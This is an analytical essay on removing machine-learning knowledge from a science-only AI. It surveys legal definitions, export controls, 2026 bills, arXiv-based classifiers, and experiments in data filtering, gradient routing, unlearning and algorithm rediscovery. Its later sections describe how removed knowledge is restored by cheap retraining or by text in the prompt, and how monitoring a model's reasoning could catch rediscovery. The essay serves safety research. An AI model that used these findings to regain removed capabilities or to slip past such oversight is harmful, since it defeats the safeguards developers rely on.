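Only the exclusions separate machine learning from statistics. The Commission excludes from the definition systems that improve or speed up well-established optimisation methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods". It accepts that these models can infer, but says they do not go beyond basic data processing. It treats many years of established use as one sign of this. It is not entirely clear whether the wording excludes regression itself or only software that speeds it up. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system*, took this to exclude systems based on logistic regression, and reported that the Commission had been asked to exclude them.

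The Commission counts layered neural networks as deep learning and deep learning as machine learning, so the network falls within the definition unless an exclusion applies. The guidelines exclude any system "whose performance can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", even if it technically relies on machine learning. The Commission's examples of such rules are mostly averages. If the reaction rate barely changed from day to day, a plain average might predict it as well as the network does, and the network would then be excluded. A network of the same design would be covered if the reaction varied more. The network would also be excluded if the plant used it only to replace a slow part of an established physical simulation.

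Size does not provide a clear dividing line either. Logistic regression is a neural network with one layer and one unit, so the Commission has excluded the smallest possible network without saying how many units a network needs to be included.

The guidelines give many worked examples, including these:

| System | Ruling | Reason the Commission gives |
|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | Outside | Does not go beyond basic data processing |
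| Learned model of clouds or turbulence in a weather forecast | Outside | Speeds up an established simulation |
| Last week's average temperature as tomorrow's forecast | Outside | Performs no better than a basic rule |
| Chess program that searches ahead using fixed rules | Outside | Does not need to learn from data |
| Early expert system for medical diagnosis | Inside | Draws conclusions from knowledge that experts encoded |
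| Spam filter trained on labelled emails | Inside | Learns a mapping from examples |
| Grouping of chemical compounds to find new drugs | Inside | Finds patterns in unlabelled data |

Some of these rulings are hard to reconcile. A programmer can build a good spam filter with logistic regression, and it would belong in both the first row and the sixth. The chess program works by search, yet the Commission lists "search and optimisation methods" among the AI techniques that can bring a system under the definition. Statisticians have grouped data into clusters for decades, so if long use makes a method basic, the ruling in the last row should be reversed.

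Lawyers criticised the European Commission's draft guidelines as soon as they appeared. In *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), Data Protection Report found no obvious logic behind the examples and said that they magnify the contradictions in recital 12 about rules written by people, but it expected businesses to welcome the exclusion of regression. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties concluded in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) that the guidelines left the definition unclear. When the Commission published the draft, it said it would update the guidelines based on experience. The final text still warns against applying the definition mechanically and says that no exhaustive list is possible.

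This vagueness is workable in a law because most AI systems carry no obligations under the Act, regulators can examine doubtful cases closely, and courts can settle disputes. It is more of a problem for a data filter, which has to sort millions of documents mechanically, with no appeal process to correct its mistakes.

The larger difficulty is that the Commission's guidelines classify finished systems, while a filter has to classify knowledge. The learned model of turbulence falls outside the definition, but the meteorologist who builds it may use the same training methods as the developer of a language model. A filter that kept everything outside the definition would therefore keep instructions for training a neural network. The guidelines draw the line by purpose, performance and the age of a method, none of which shows whether a document would help a reader build an AI system.

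### Export controls on neural networks

Export controls are more relevant here because they can cover technical know-how as well as products. In November 2018 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security asked for comments on which emerging technologies are essential to national security. Its *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018) listed 14 broad categories, one of which was artificial intelligence and machine learning. The first of that category's eleven entries was neural networks and deep learning, and the Bureau gave time series prediction and classification as examples. Other entries included reinforcement learning, speech recognition, scheduling and AI chips.

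As a definition, the list can be criticized for mixing methods with uses and hardware, and many of the uses are older than the methods. An economist who forecasts inflation with a regression is doing time series prediction, and a biologist who estimates whether a dose will kill an insect is doing classification. The list also puts related mathematics under unrelated headings. "Automated analysis algorithms" come under data analytics, modeling and simulation under logistics, and flight control algorithms under hypersonics. A backward pass could fall under several of these headings, depending on who runs it. However, the Bureau offered the categories as a starting point and asked the public how to narrow them.

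In the notice, the Bureau also said that it did not seek to extend its authority to "fundamental research", which in the export rules broadly means research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. A control on these terms could stop a company from exporting its private training recipes, but it would not cover the papers and textbooks that make up the training data of a science-only AI.

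In January 2020, the Bureau restricted a very narrow type of AI software, specially designed to train neural networks to analyse geospatial imagery such as satellite pictures. Software for sorting holiday photographs trains its networks in much the same way, so the restriction depended on the software's purpose. A filter modeled on it would therefore remove very little of the knowledge needed to build a successor.

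### Bills on superintelligence and self-improving AI

Several US bills of 2026 address AI that builds better AI. The broadest is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The definition also covers systems that could easily be modified to reach human level. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, gave the threshold as a system that "exceeds" human ability, which would exclude one that only equals it.

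The bill bears on AI research because it would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying any system that has even one of six "precursor" characteristics. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), an opinion piece against the bill, points out that the text uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it. It also argues that the ban would cover models already in use, since the bill's sponsors said in a press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI".

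Drawing the line by capability avoids having to decide whether least squares belongs to statistics or machine learning, but a science-only AI might cross that line without any machine learning knowledge. For example, it could greatly accelerate AI research by designing a much faster chip or finding a way to multiply large matrices with less computation. A regulator might answer that speeding up the hardware is not the same as speeding up the research, but the quoted wording does not clearly support that distinction. The developer also could not test the system until it was trained, and so would have to guess which training documents would produce the capability.

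The *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would provide for measuring AI research done by AI but would not restrict it. The bill repeatedly uses the phrase "research on or development of an artificial intelligence system" without defining it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that sets technical standards, would track how well AI systems can do such research on their own. A company that signs an agreement with NIST to have a frontier model evaluated before release would have to disclose, on request, how far AI had helped to develop the model. It might provide figures it already keeps, or an estimate of how much of that work AI did without human review. The office of Rep. George Whitesides justifies the bill in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* by saying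 that the government has no reliable way to track how quickly these abilities are growing inside companies.

The missing definition probably causes few problems there. Most technical work on a frontier model is AI development by anyone's standard, and each company's records would settle the rest. The phrase would be much harder to apply in a chemistry department where students train their own neural networks.

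Other lawmakers use scale to decide what to regulate. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act places its main duties on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan includes "frontier model" and "model weight" among the key terms the draft defines, but not AI research. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three more bills, all of which would set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. A separate part of the EU's AI Act also uses scale, presuming that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

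An inspector can check revenue and operation counts, so scale gives a clearer line than any list of techniques. Scale cannot guide a filter, because a textbook chapter on backpropagation is equally useful for a network of any size, but it could support a limit on the computing power that a science-only AI may use.

### arXiv's categories and classifiers trained on them

Catalogues sort documents, as a data filter must. The most relevant catalogue is that of arXiv, the public archive where researchers in physics, mathematics and computer science post their papers. It has two categories called "Machine Learning". The computer science category, cs.LG, covers all aspects of machine learning research and also accepts applications of machine learning to other subjects. The statistics category, stat.ML, covers much the same topics where the work has a statistical or theoretical grounding. Authors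 choose a primary category and can cross-list a paper in others, but moderators can overrule them.

arXiv can list a paper in several categories, so it doesn't have to decide whether the paper belongs to machine learning or to another field, as a filter must. For example, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues' paper on diffusion models appears in both machine learning categories, a neuroscience category, and a physics category called "Disordered Systems and Neural Networks". The physics category also includes research on spin glasses, the magnets whose mathematics Hopfield adapted to store memories.

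A developer could drop every paper that has either machine learning label, and anyone could check whether the developer had followed this rule. But cs.LG includes applications of machine learning, so the filter would discard papers on molecules and materials along with papers on optimizers. It would also keep any explanation of network training that an author had filed only under geophysics or optimal control. Authors choose labels by convention, based on where they expect to find readers, and this is only loosely related to what a reader could learn to build.

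Most scientific papers have no arXiv label, so the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, trained a classifier to predict one. In *Identifying the Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Text* (2020), James Dunham, Jennifer Melot and Dewey Murdick treated authors' own choices of category as the correct answers, then applied the classifier to much larger collections. They counted a paper as AI if it belonged to any of seven categories, including cs.LG, stat.ML, computer vision and robotics. Of the papers the classifier picked, 83% had one of those labels (a precision of 0.83), and it found 85% of the papers that did (a recall of 0.85).

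Those figures are good enough for counting how much AI research a country publishes, because the two kinds of error partly cancel, but in a filter they don't. In a collection with 100,000 AI papers, a filter with the same error rates would leave 15,000 of them in the training data and wrongly remove about 17,400 papers on other subjects. The remaining AI papers would almost certainly mention the transformer and the balance between model size and the amount of training text, the two ideas that Gundlach and colleagues found most valuable.

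CSET's task was also easier than the one a science-only AI would require. Its classifier had to recognise AI in general, and a paper on robot grippers or machine translation is easy to tell from one on statistics. Papers near the border with statistics are harder to classify. A paper on regression with many variables could go under stat.ML, which counted as AI, or under arXiv's category for statistical methodology, which did not. Authors are likely to disagree about where such papers belong. If two authors write nearly identical papers and only one chooses stat.ML, a classifier that treats the papers alike will be wrong about one of them. A better language model would not remove that error, because the labels are inconsistent.

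Developers who filter training data also use classifiers, and they can choose the threshold. A lower threshold would catch more of the 15,000 missed papers, but it would also remove more papers from outside machine learning. The papers most likely to be removed are those that most resemble machine learning, in numerical optimization, statistical physics and the fitting of physical models to data.

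## Removing one field of knowledge while keeping its neighbour

An imperfect filter may still be good enough, depending on what a model learns from the unwanted text that gets through and what it fails to learn because the filter removed useful text. Researchers have measured both effects for subjects such as medicine, biological weapons and viral proteins. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that removes machine learning from a model and tests whether its knowledge of statistics remains, so for now the evidence has to come from other pairs of neighbouring subjects.

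### Filtering whole documents

A document filter scores every document in the corpus with a classifier trained on labelled examples, and deletes those above a threshold. Because a corpus can hold hundreds of millions of documents, O'Brien and colleagues added a first step that needed little computation. They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on biology related to weapons. About 92% of the documents in the corpus contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks. A classifier could then examine the rest. For the main stage of training, however, they used the list of terms alone and deleted 8.4% of the documents. In a shorter final stage of training, adding the classifier reduced the share deleted from 9.4% to 5.0%. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

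The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and gave them a multiple-choice test of weapons-related biology. Always choosing the longest answer would have scored 46%, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model never sees the choices side by side, and the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance on it. Filtering did not appear to reduce the models' abilities outside biology.

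Chen and colleagues also tested the model on harmless chemistry and biology, the subjects closest to what they removed. The filter they chose lowered accuracy on weapons questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. It caused no significant loss on any harmless test. Among the harmless subjects, stricter settings hurt chemistry and biology most.

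On synthetic test documents, Chen and colleagues' best classifier was a large language model that judged each document against a written definition of harmful content. But when they added it to the filter as a second check, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real documents differ too much from synthetic ones, and that a classifier trained on labelled examples picks up distinctions that are hard to put into a prompt. A developer who used a language model and a written definition to filter out machine learning could have the same problem.

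### Filtering single tokens

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) wanted to remove a model's knowledge of medicine and keep its knowledge of biology. If a farming article has one paragraph on vaccines, a document filter must either keep the article and let some medicine through, or discard a useful article. Rathi and Radford avoided this choice by filtering individual tokens.

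Token filtering begins with a classifier that labels every token in the corpus. In the sentence "The nurse had to insert the catheter before lunch", it should label the whole phrase "insert the catheter" as medical. Rathi and Radford then tried two ways of handling the medical words. With loss masking, the model reads the full sentence, but training ignores its errors in predicting those words. Token removal also ignores these errors, and it replaces the words with a placeholder so the model never reads them.

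Rathi and Radford got their first labels from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features. About 600 of these features related to medicine. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, or if it was next to a medical token and activated at least one. They used these labels to train a classifier that could label the whole corpus with much less compute. The classifier uses the text on both sides of a token, because a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security.

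Medicine and biology have no natural border, so Rathi and Radford drew one to suit the medical exams they planned to use. They counted virology, neurology and human physiology as medicine, but not epidemiology, psychiatry or non-medical biochemistry. A developer could draw a similarly arbitrary border between machine learning and statistics, but the filter would then protect only against the knowledge the developer had classed as machine learning.

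Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. They measured the effect of filtering as a compute slowdown, which is how many times less computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest model, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token removal. Training a model of that size takes roughly 4 × 10²⁰ operations, so on medical text the document-filtered model did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 10¹⁹ operations, and the token-removal model did about as well as one trained with 6 × 10¹⁶. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

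The largest filtered models also scored close to chance on questions from Indian and American medical exams. When asked how adults usually get botulism, one of them listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

Filtering out medical tokens slightly lowered scores on biology questions but did not affect scores in other sciences or in subjects outside science. In a separate series of models with 521 million parameters, Rathi and Radford varied the share of text they removed from 3% to 50%. For the same loss of performance on medicine, token filtering consistently harmed performance on biology less than document filtering did, because documents mix subjects. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only about half the tokens in them were medical. Document filtering also left a good deal of medical text in the training data, since 77% of all documents contained at least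 one medical token.

Filtering became much less effective when Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped a small share of the labels. A stricter threshold can make up for a poor classifier if the model is large enough, but it lowered performance in all areas. Filtering that began 40% of the way through training was about ten times less effective than filtering from the start.

### Gradient routing

Gradient routing keeps the unwanted text in the corpus and tries to confine what the model learns from it to a part of the network that the developer can delete. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, describe a version that works as follows:

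1. The developer reserves a small part of every layer. In their main experiment it was 1 of 32 attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention operation, and 64 of 4,096 other units.
2. When the model trains on text labelled as the unwanted subject, the software sets the gradient to zero everywhere outside the reserved part, so only that part changes.
3. When it trains on text that is confidently labelled as something else, the software switches the reserved part off, and the rest of the network learns to work without it.
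4. Text with uncertain labels trains the whole network in the ordinary way.
5. After training, the developer sets the reserved part to zero.

The main advantage is that the method tolerates missed labels. Once the reserved part has begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the same subject also changes mostly that part. Shilov and colleagues measured this in a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, where Spanish was the subject to remove. In one run, the labels missed 144 million Spanish tokens. After the deletion, the model retained about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens.

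In their main experiment, Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They compared gradient routing with a weak filter, which deleted only biology articles, and a strict one, which also deleted articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The weak filter made the model worse at predicting text on those three neighbouring subjects, even though every article on them stayed in the corpus, evidently because the model had been using its knowledge of biology to predict that text. Gradient routing removed more biology than either filter. It damaged the neighbouring subjects less than the strict filter but more than the weak one, and it slowed learning of general knowledge by about 5%. The models were small, and the experiment measured only how well they predicted text.

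In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave each unwanted subject its own small module, which a developer can switch on or off. The unwanted subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, and the material to be kept was web pages, general scientific papers and code in other languages. With a module switched off, an 800-million-parameter model lost about as much knowledge of that subject as if it had been filtered out of the training data. The model did nearly as well on the material to be kept as one trained on everything. As model size rose from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened on the removed subjects and stayed small on the others.

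Lisp is closely related to other programming languages, and nuclear physics to the rest of physics, so this result is encouraging. But the score for kept material combines web pages, papers and code, so damage to a single neighbouring field such as particle physics could easily go unnoticed.

### Unlearning on closely related subjects

Unlearning methods train a finished model to do badly on the forget set while keeping its performance on the retain set the same. Negative preference optimization (NPO) makes the unwanted answers less probable. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes the network's activations for unwanted text towards a random direction and keeps its activations for other text unchanged.

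Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*, tested both methods on pairs of subjects about as close as machine learning and statistics. They used multiple-choice questions and a model with 7 billion parameters. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Subject | Aim | Original model | After NPO | After RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
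| Economics | Forget | 54.9 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| Econometrics | Keep | 43.9 | 0.0 | 37.7 |
| Physics | Forget | 40.4 | 0.0 | 12.7 |
| Mathematics | Keep | 34.9 | 3.0 | 30.0 |
| Law | Forget | 39.9 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Jurisprudence | Keep | 62.0 | 0.0 | 46.3 |

NPO destroyed the neighbours along with the target. RMU looks much more selective, but its 4% score on economics is well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, because only 16% of its answers named one of the options. Those answers were right about as often as guesses would be. Among answers that named an option, accuracy fell from 46% to 42% in econometrics, from 36% to 32% in mathematics, and from 66% to 54% in jurisprudence.

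Economics and econometrics are the most relevant pair, because econometrics is largely the statistics that economists use. The econometrics score fell only slightly, which suggests that a model can lose a subject and keep its statistical tools. This evidence is weak, though. The econometrics test has only 114 questions, so a change of this size could be chance. The original model was also not far above guessing in mathematics, so its score there could not fall much.

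Kim and colleagues' own method, CURE, had the best scores. It lowered the physics score to 0.8% and left the mathematics score unchanged. It does this by checking each draft answer for forbidden content and rewriting it where necessary. The underlying model still has all its physics knowledge, so CURE does not pass the removal test.

Even methods that change the weights may leave the knowledge in place. When Deeb and Roger retrained models on some of the unlearned facts, accuracy on the others returned to 88% of its original level. They also warn that testing unlearning on facts a model learned late in training can make it look more thorough than it is. A model's knowledge of machine learning comes mostly from pretraining, and Deeb and Roger found unlearning to be weak on facts learned at that stage.

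### Restoring what a filter removed

Filtering holds up better under retraining. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of weapons-related biology text, while earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps. Training on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge. In Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia model, restoring biology knowledge took 13 million tokens of biology text after RMU, 85 million after the weak filter, and 92 million after the strict filter or gradient routing.

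Rathi and Radford found that document filtering had a smaller advantage over RMU than token removal did. In their largest models, restoring medical knowledge took 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as after RMU, and 13 times as many after token removal.

Removed knowledge can still be inexpensive to restore. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the computation to reverse O'Brien and colleagues' filter would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable text. Getting that text can be harder. O'Brien and colleagues note that the data sets and tests they relied on had cost more than $200,000 to make. Suitable text for machine learning is easy to get, because anyone can download the field's textbooks, papers and code.

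Maiwald and colleagues ran their own experiment on models that read protein sequences instead of text. They removed from the training data every protein that a standard database attributes to a virus, a much clearer boundary than any between academic subjects. Models with up to 3 billion parameters got worse at viral proteins and stayed about the same on others. Restoring the lost ability took at most about $80 of rented computing power. The removal was also incomplete, because the filtered models still learned something about viral proteins from non-viral ones. As the models grew, the filtered ones gained about 36% of the improvement that unfiltered ones showed in predicting the effects of viral mutations.

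For a science-only AI, text in the prompt may matter more than retraining. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions about biology papers, then tested their filtered models on them with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's processing of forbidden text, prevented this, but no defence they tried withstood retraining combined with a helpful prompt.

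A science-only AI would read papers as part of its work. If a paper explained how to train a deep network, the system could use the explanation even if its training data contained no mention of neural networks. The developer would therefore have to filter everything the system reads in use as well as its training data.

### From medicine to machine learning

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, and fails for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly finds that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. Recipe knowledge, such as Muon's coefficients or the best balance between model size and training text, fits O'Brien and colleagues' description well because it is precise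 and a model is unlikely to pick it up from a chemistry textbook.

Machine learning methods such as backpropagation are harder to separate from neighbouring fields than medical knowledge is from biology. Medical exams test which drug treats which disease, and few biology texts cover that. A paper on weather forecasting, however, may well explain backpropagation under its other name, the adjoint method.

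*Alignment Pretraining* (2026), the closest experiment to removing machine learning knowledge, examines whether text about AI affects how well-behaved a model becomes. It used a keyword filter that flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, and the resulting models did about as well as others on general tests. This is mildly reassuring about how much a very broad filter harms general performance. But the filter looked for discussion of AI systems, much of which doesn't teach how to build one, and it would have missed an explanation of gradients that never mentioned AI. General tests are also weak evidence of whether a model can still do numerical optimization.

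A direct experiment would need two exams, one on network design and training and the other on regression, numerical optimization and fitting physical models. The first would need more than multiple-choice questions, since a developer would also want to know whether the model could get a small network to train.

It is also uncertain how well filtering would work on the largest models. Rathi and Radford, Maiwald and colleagues, and Roland and colleagues all found that filtering removes more as models grow, but the largest model in any of these filtering experiments had 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading system. Rathi and Radford caution that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few samples the filter misses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this as an open question, along with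 whether filtering one domain has substantial unintended effects on another.

### A trillion-token corpus

Suppose that a corpus of 1 trillion tokens contains 10 billion on machine learning and 30 billion on statistics and optimization. A filter catches 95% of the machine learning text and wrongly flags 30% of the neighbouring text. A stricter threshold might catch 99% and flag 60%. These figures are invented, but the trade-off is real:

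| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning tokens that remain | 0.5 billion | 0.1 billion |
| Useful neighbouring tokens lost | 9 billion | 18 billion |
| Useful share of the deleted text | 49% | 65% |

The half a billion tokens left behind are equivalent to 50,000 papers of 10,000 tokens each, and exceed the 300 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used in their longest retraining runs. They would probably teach the model less per token than concentrated retraining does, because they are a tiny part of the corpus. But a classifier tends to miss the documents that look least like machine learning, such as the particle physics paper that contains a rule for step sizes.

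The 9 billion lost tokens are less than 1% of the corpus, so losing them might not noticeably change the model's score on a general exam. But they are 30% of the corpus's text on statistics and optimization, and most would come from the topics closest to machine learning, such as stochastic approximation.

Gradient routing might reduce the harm from text that the labels miss. In Shilov and colleagues' largest bilingual model, unlabelled Spanish had at most 2% of its normal effect as long as no more than 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. At that rate, a model would learn no more from half a billion missed tokens than it normally would from 10 million. However, this result may not carry over to machine learning and statistics, which share most of their vocabulary and nearly all their notation, whereas English and Spanish share few words.

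### Papers that belong to both fields

Suppose an 8,000-token chemistry paper describes training a network to predict the energies of molecules. Of these tokens, 6,000 cover the molecules, the quantum calculations and the results, and 1,500 cover the network and how the chemists trained it. The remaining 500 define the loss (a sum of squared errors in the energies) and its gradient.

A document filter has to keep or delete all 8,000 tokens of a chemistry paper that fits a neural network to a set of energies. A token filter could keep the chemistry and remove the 1,500 tokens about the network, including its architecture, step size and length of training. Another 500 tokens are harder to classify, because the same sentences could appear in a paper that fits a conventional formula to the same energies. A classifier that uses context might label them as machine learning in the first paper and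 chemistry in the second, in which case the model would still learn them from the second.

Gradient routing would probably also leave those 500 tokens' worth of knowledge in place. Training on neural network papers would store knowledge of the gradient in the reserved part of the model, but training on weather and seismic imaging papers would store it in the rest, where it would survive the deletion. This is the right outcome for a system that has to do science, but it also means the method can remove only knowledge that is not part of the neighbouring fields.

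Removing the 1,500 tokens also removes information that chemists need. A network's predictions are often unreliable for molecules unlike those it trained on, so a chemist who wants to use a predicted energy needs to know that a network produced it and which molecules were in the training data. MIRI's idea of translating papers into bare facts would have the same problem. If the translation kept the energy but left out the network, the science-only AI would lack the information needed to judge when the number is reliable.

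## Whether a model can rebuild machine learning from what remains

Even after a filter removes every document about an idea, a capable model can work the idea out if it still knows the facts that imply it. For example, a model that has never read about backpropagation could derive it from the chain rule and the fact that a long calculation is a series of short ones.

A developer who wants to keep C out of the model could delete A or B, but physics needs both. Weakening the model's reasoning in general would ruin it as a scientist. The developer could also train the model to reason normally except when the conclusion is C. But networks tend to learn simple rules, and a rule with an arbitrary exception isn't simple. The exception would probably either fail when someone rewords the problem or spread to other conclusions that the model needs.

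This argument applies only to implications that a model can follow and has some reason to look for. The chain rule was nearly three centuries old before control engineers used it to run a backward pass through many steps. Some knowledge also can't be derived from other fields, since nothing in calculus or chemistry implies the best coefficients for the Muon optimizer.

### Removing everything that leads to gradient descent

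Yang proposes an experiment that addresses inference by removing a result together with its "forget-closure", meaning everything that would reveal it, including its lemmas and equivalent formulations. An external checker, such as a proof assistant or a hidden set of test cases, then tests whether the model has rediscovered the result. Yang reports no experiments but suggests starting with a theorem of moderate difficulty or a text-searching algorithm.

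If a developer tried this with gradient descent, the closure would take in a large part of science:

| Part of the closure | Example | Who else needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct statement | Cauchy's method of 1847 | Anyone who solves large systems of equations |
| Lemma | The derivative as a rate of change | Nearly all of physics and chemistry |
| Same method, other name | Moving atoms along the forces on them until a molecule settles | Computational chemists |
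| Same method as a physical process | Langevin's equation without the random kicks | Statistical physicists |
| Special case | The running average | Every laboratory |

The third row belongs there because the force on each atom is the negative gradient of the energy, so moving atoms along the forces is gradient descent.

Arithmetic, algebra, logic and tables of facts such as boiling points would survive, and these might be enough to start again. In the reaction-rate example, a guess of k = 1 gives a loss of 4.82 and k = 1.1 gives 3.89. A system with no concept of a derivative could still find that raising k lowers the loss, and could keep raising it until the loss stopped falling. Dividing the change in the loss by the change in k gives −9.3, close to the true gradient of −9.8. The ratio converges as the changes get smaller, and a system that detected this would be on its way to reinventing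 calculus. Without the backward pass, it would still have to change each parameter separately, which is infeasible for a network with billions of them.

Recipes have a much smaller closure. A developer could delete Muon's coefficients, and the few documents that discuss them, without removing any physics. A closure is large when many other facts lead to the result, so the methods whose removal would take out the most other knowledge also tend to be the easiest to rediscover.

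### Which knowledge is hard to rediscover

Roger (2024), in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, sorts information by how hard it would be for an AI to rediscover. He puts virology among the hardest, along with facts about the AI's own situation, such as who runs the laboratory that built it. Thinking harder doesn't reveal which protein a virus uses to enter a cell. He expects an AI could probably rediscover other things with enough time to think, including common types of software vulnerability, ways to persuade people, and strategies by which an AI might gain power.

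Roger would remove this easier material as well, if developers do at least basic monitoring of the model's written reasoning. Working something out takes more steps than remembering it, which gives a monitor more to read. A model that has to derive backpropagation, for example, may leave pages of unusual calculation. For a science-only AI, this may be the best argument for using a filter even if it cannot prevent rediscovery.

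Machine learning falls partly into each of Roger's groups. Backpropagation is like a software vulnerability because a long enough derivation produces it, while the right balance between model size and training text is more like virology because nobody can derive it. However, a virologist needs a laboratory to recover lost facts, whereas an AI that already runs simulations has the equipment to recover many training recipes.

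Roger concedes that removal cannot stop an AI from rediscovering information or from learning it again when someone puts it in the prompt. He expects this problem to grow as AI systems improve, and he does not think removal would work against a radically superintelligent AI. He wants to use it in the period when AI systems first become both very useful and very dangerous.

### An evolutionary search for learning algorithms

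*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) showed that a blind search can find parts of machine learning without being given any calculus. Each candidate algorithm was a short program with three parts: Setup runs once at the start, Predict turns an input into a prediction, and Learn receives the right answer and may change the numbers stored in memory. A program's score was its error on examples it had not learned from.

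The search kept a population of programs. At each step it picked ten at random, copied the best one, usually made a random change to the copy, and discarded the oldest program in the population. The programs were built from 65 operations that people typically learn by the end of high school. Real and colleagues deliberately left out derivatives and anything specific to machine learning.

Working programs are rare in such a space. On data that follow a simple linear rule, only about one random program in 10 million beat a hand-written one, even after the researchers removed unnecessary operations and fixed the length of each part. Evolutionary search did about five times better than random search on this task, and its advantage grew on harder ones.

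Backpropagation appeared in an experiment that gave the search far fewer choices than the full list. Real and colleagues allowed only the operations that a two-layer network uses, fixed the length of each part of the program, and generated the data with other two-layer networks. When the search had only one data set to fit, it produced a program with the right weights already written in. With 100 data sets, each needing different weights, the program had to learn them. Its Learn step computes the error, multiplies it by the second layer's weights, passes the result back to the units that were switched on, and adjusts both layers.

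A more open experiment ran 10,000 processes, allowed up to 58 operations in Predict and in Learn, let the programs grow or shrink, and used small photographs instead of artificial data. The best program told pairs of objects apart with 84.1% accuracy, against 82.2% for a hand-designed two-layer network and 77.7% for logistic regression. The program computed a correct gradient and then scaled it to a fixed length, a known optimization technique. Its model was shallow enough that the gradient is the error multiplied by two lists of numbers, so the search could find the formula without a built-in concept of slope.

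Real and colleagues also started some searches from the two-layer network and varied the task. With only 80 training examples, 8 of 30 searches added random noise inside the network, which helps prevent overfitting. None of 30 did so with 800 examples. When training had to be short, all 30 searches produced a step size that shrank as training went on, compared with 3 of 30 when there was more time. With ten kinds of object to tell apart, 24 of 30 searches set the step size from the average of the weights, and Real and colleagues don't know why. The search found these small pieces of recipe knowledge by keeping what worked.

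The researchers had built some of the most important ideas into their template, which included a step that learns from correct answers and a score based on new examples. A science-only AI would have both ideas anyway, because scientists fit models to measurements and check them against further measurements. It would also know calculus. However, the search never produced anything close to a modern network. Its programs had no loops, so the search had to discover every extra layer separately, and they handled one example at a time, so they could not express normalization across a batch of examples.

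### Models that forgot twenty algorithms

Language models search with knowledge instead of random changes. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried a version of Yang's proposal, removing each algorithm but not its whole closure. They trained three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters to forget 20 classic algorithms, one at a time, by rewarding readable answers that revealed nothing about the target algorithm. Afterwards, 90% to 96% of the models' answers to questions about the target algorithm revealed nothing about it.

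Each model then had to solve programming problems with a time limit that only an efficient method could meet. It could run Python code, and after a failed attempt a second copy of the model commented on what had gone wrong. Every model had 128 attempts per algorithm at each of three levels of help. These are the percentages of successful attempts for the largest model, Gemma-4-12B:

| Algorithm | Purpose | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step hint |
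|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huffman | Compress text | 99.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Dijkstra | Find the shortest route | 88.3 | 95.3 | 100.0 |
| Euclid | Find the largest common divisor | 37.5 | 40.6 | 67.2 |
| Prim | Connect points at the lowest total cost | 3.1 | 0.0 | 93.8 |
| Knuth–Morris–Pratt | Find a word in a text | 0.0 | 3.1 | 85.9 |
| Strassen | Multiply matrices faster | 0.0 | 0.0 | 88.3 |
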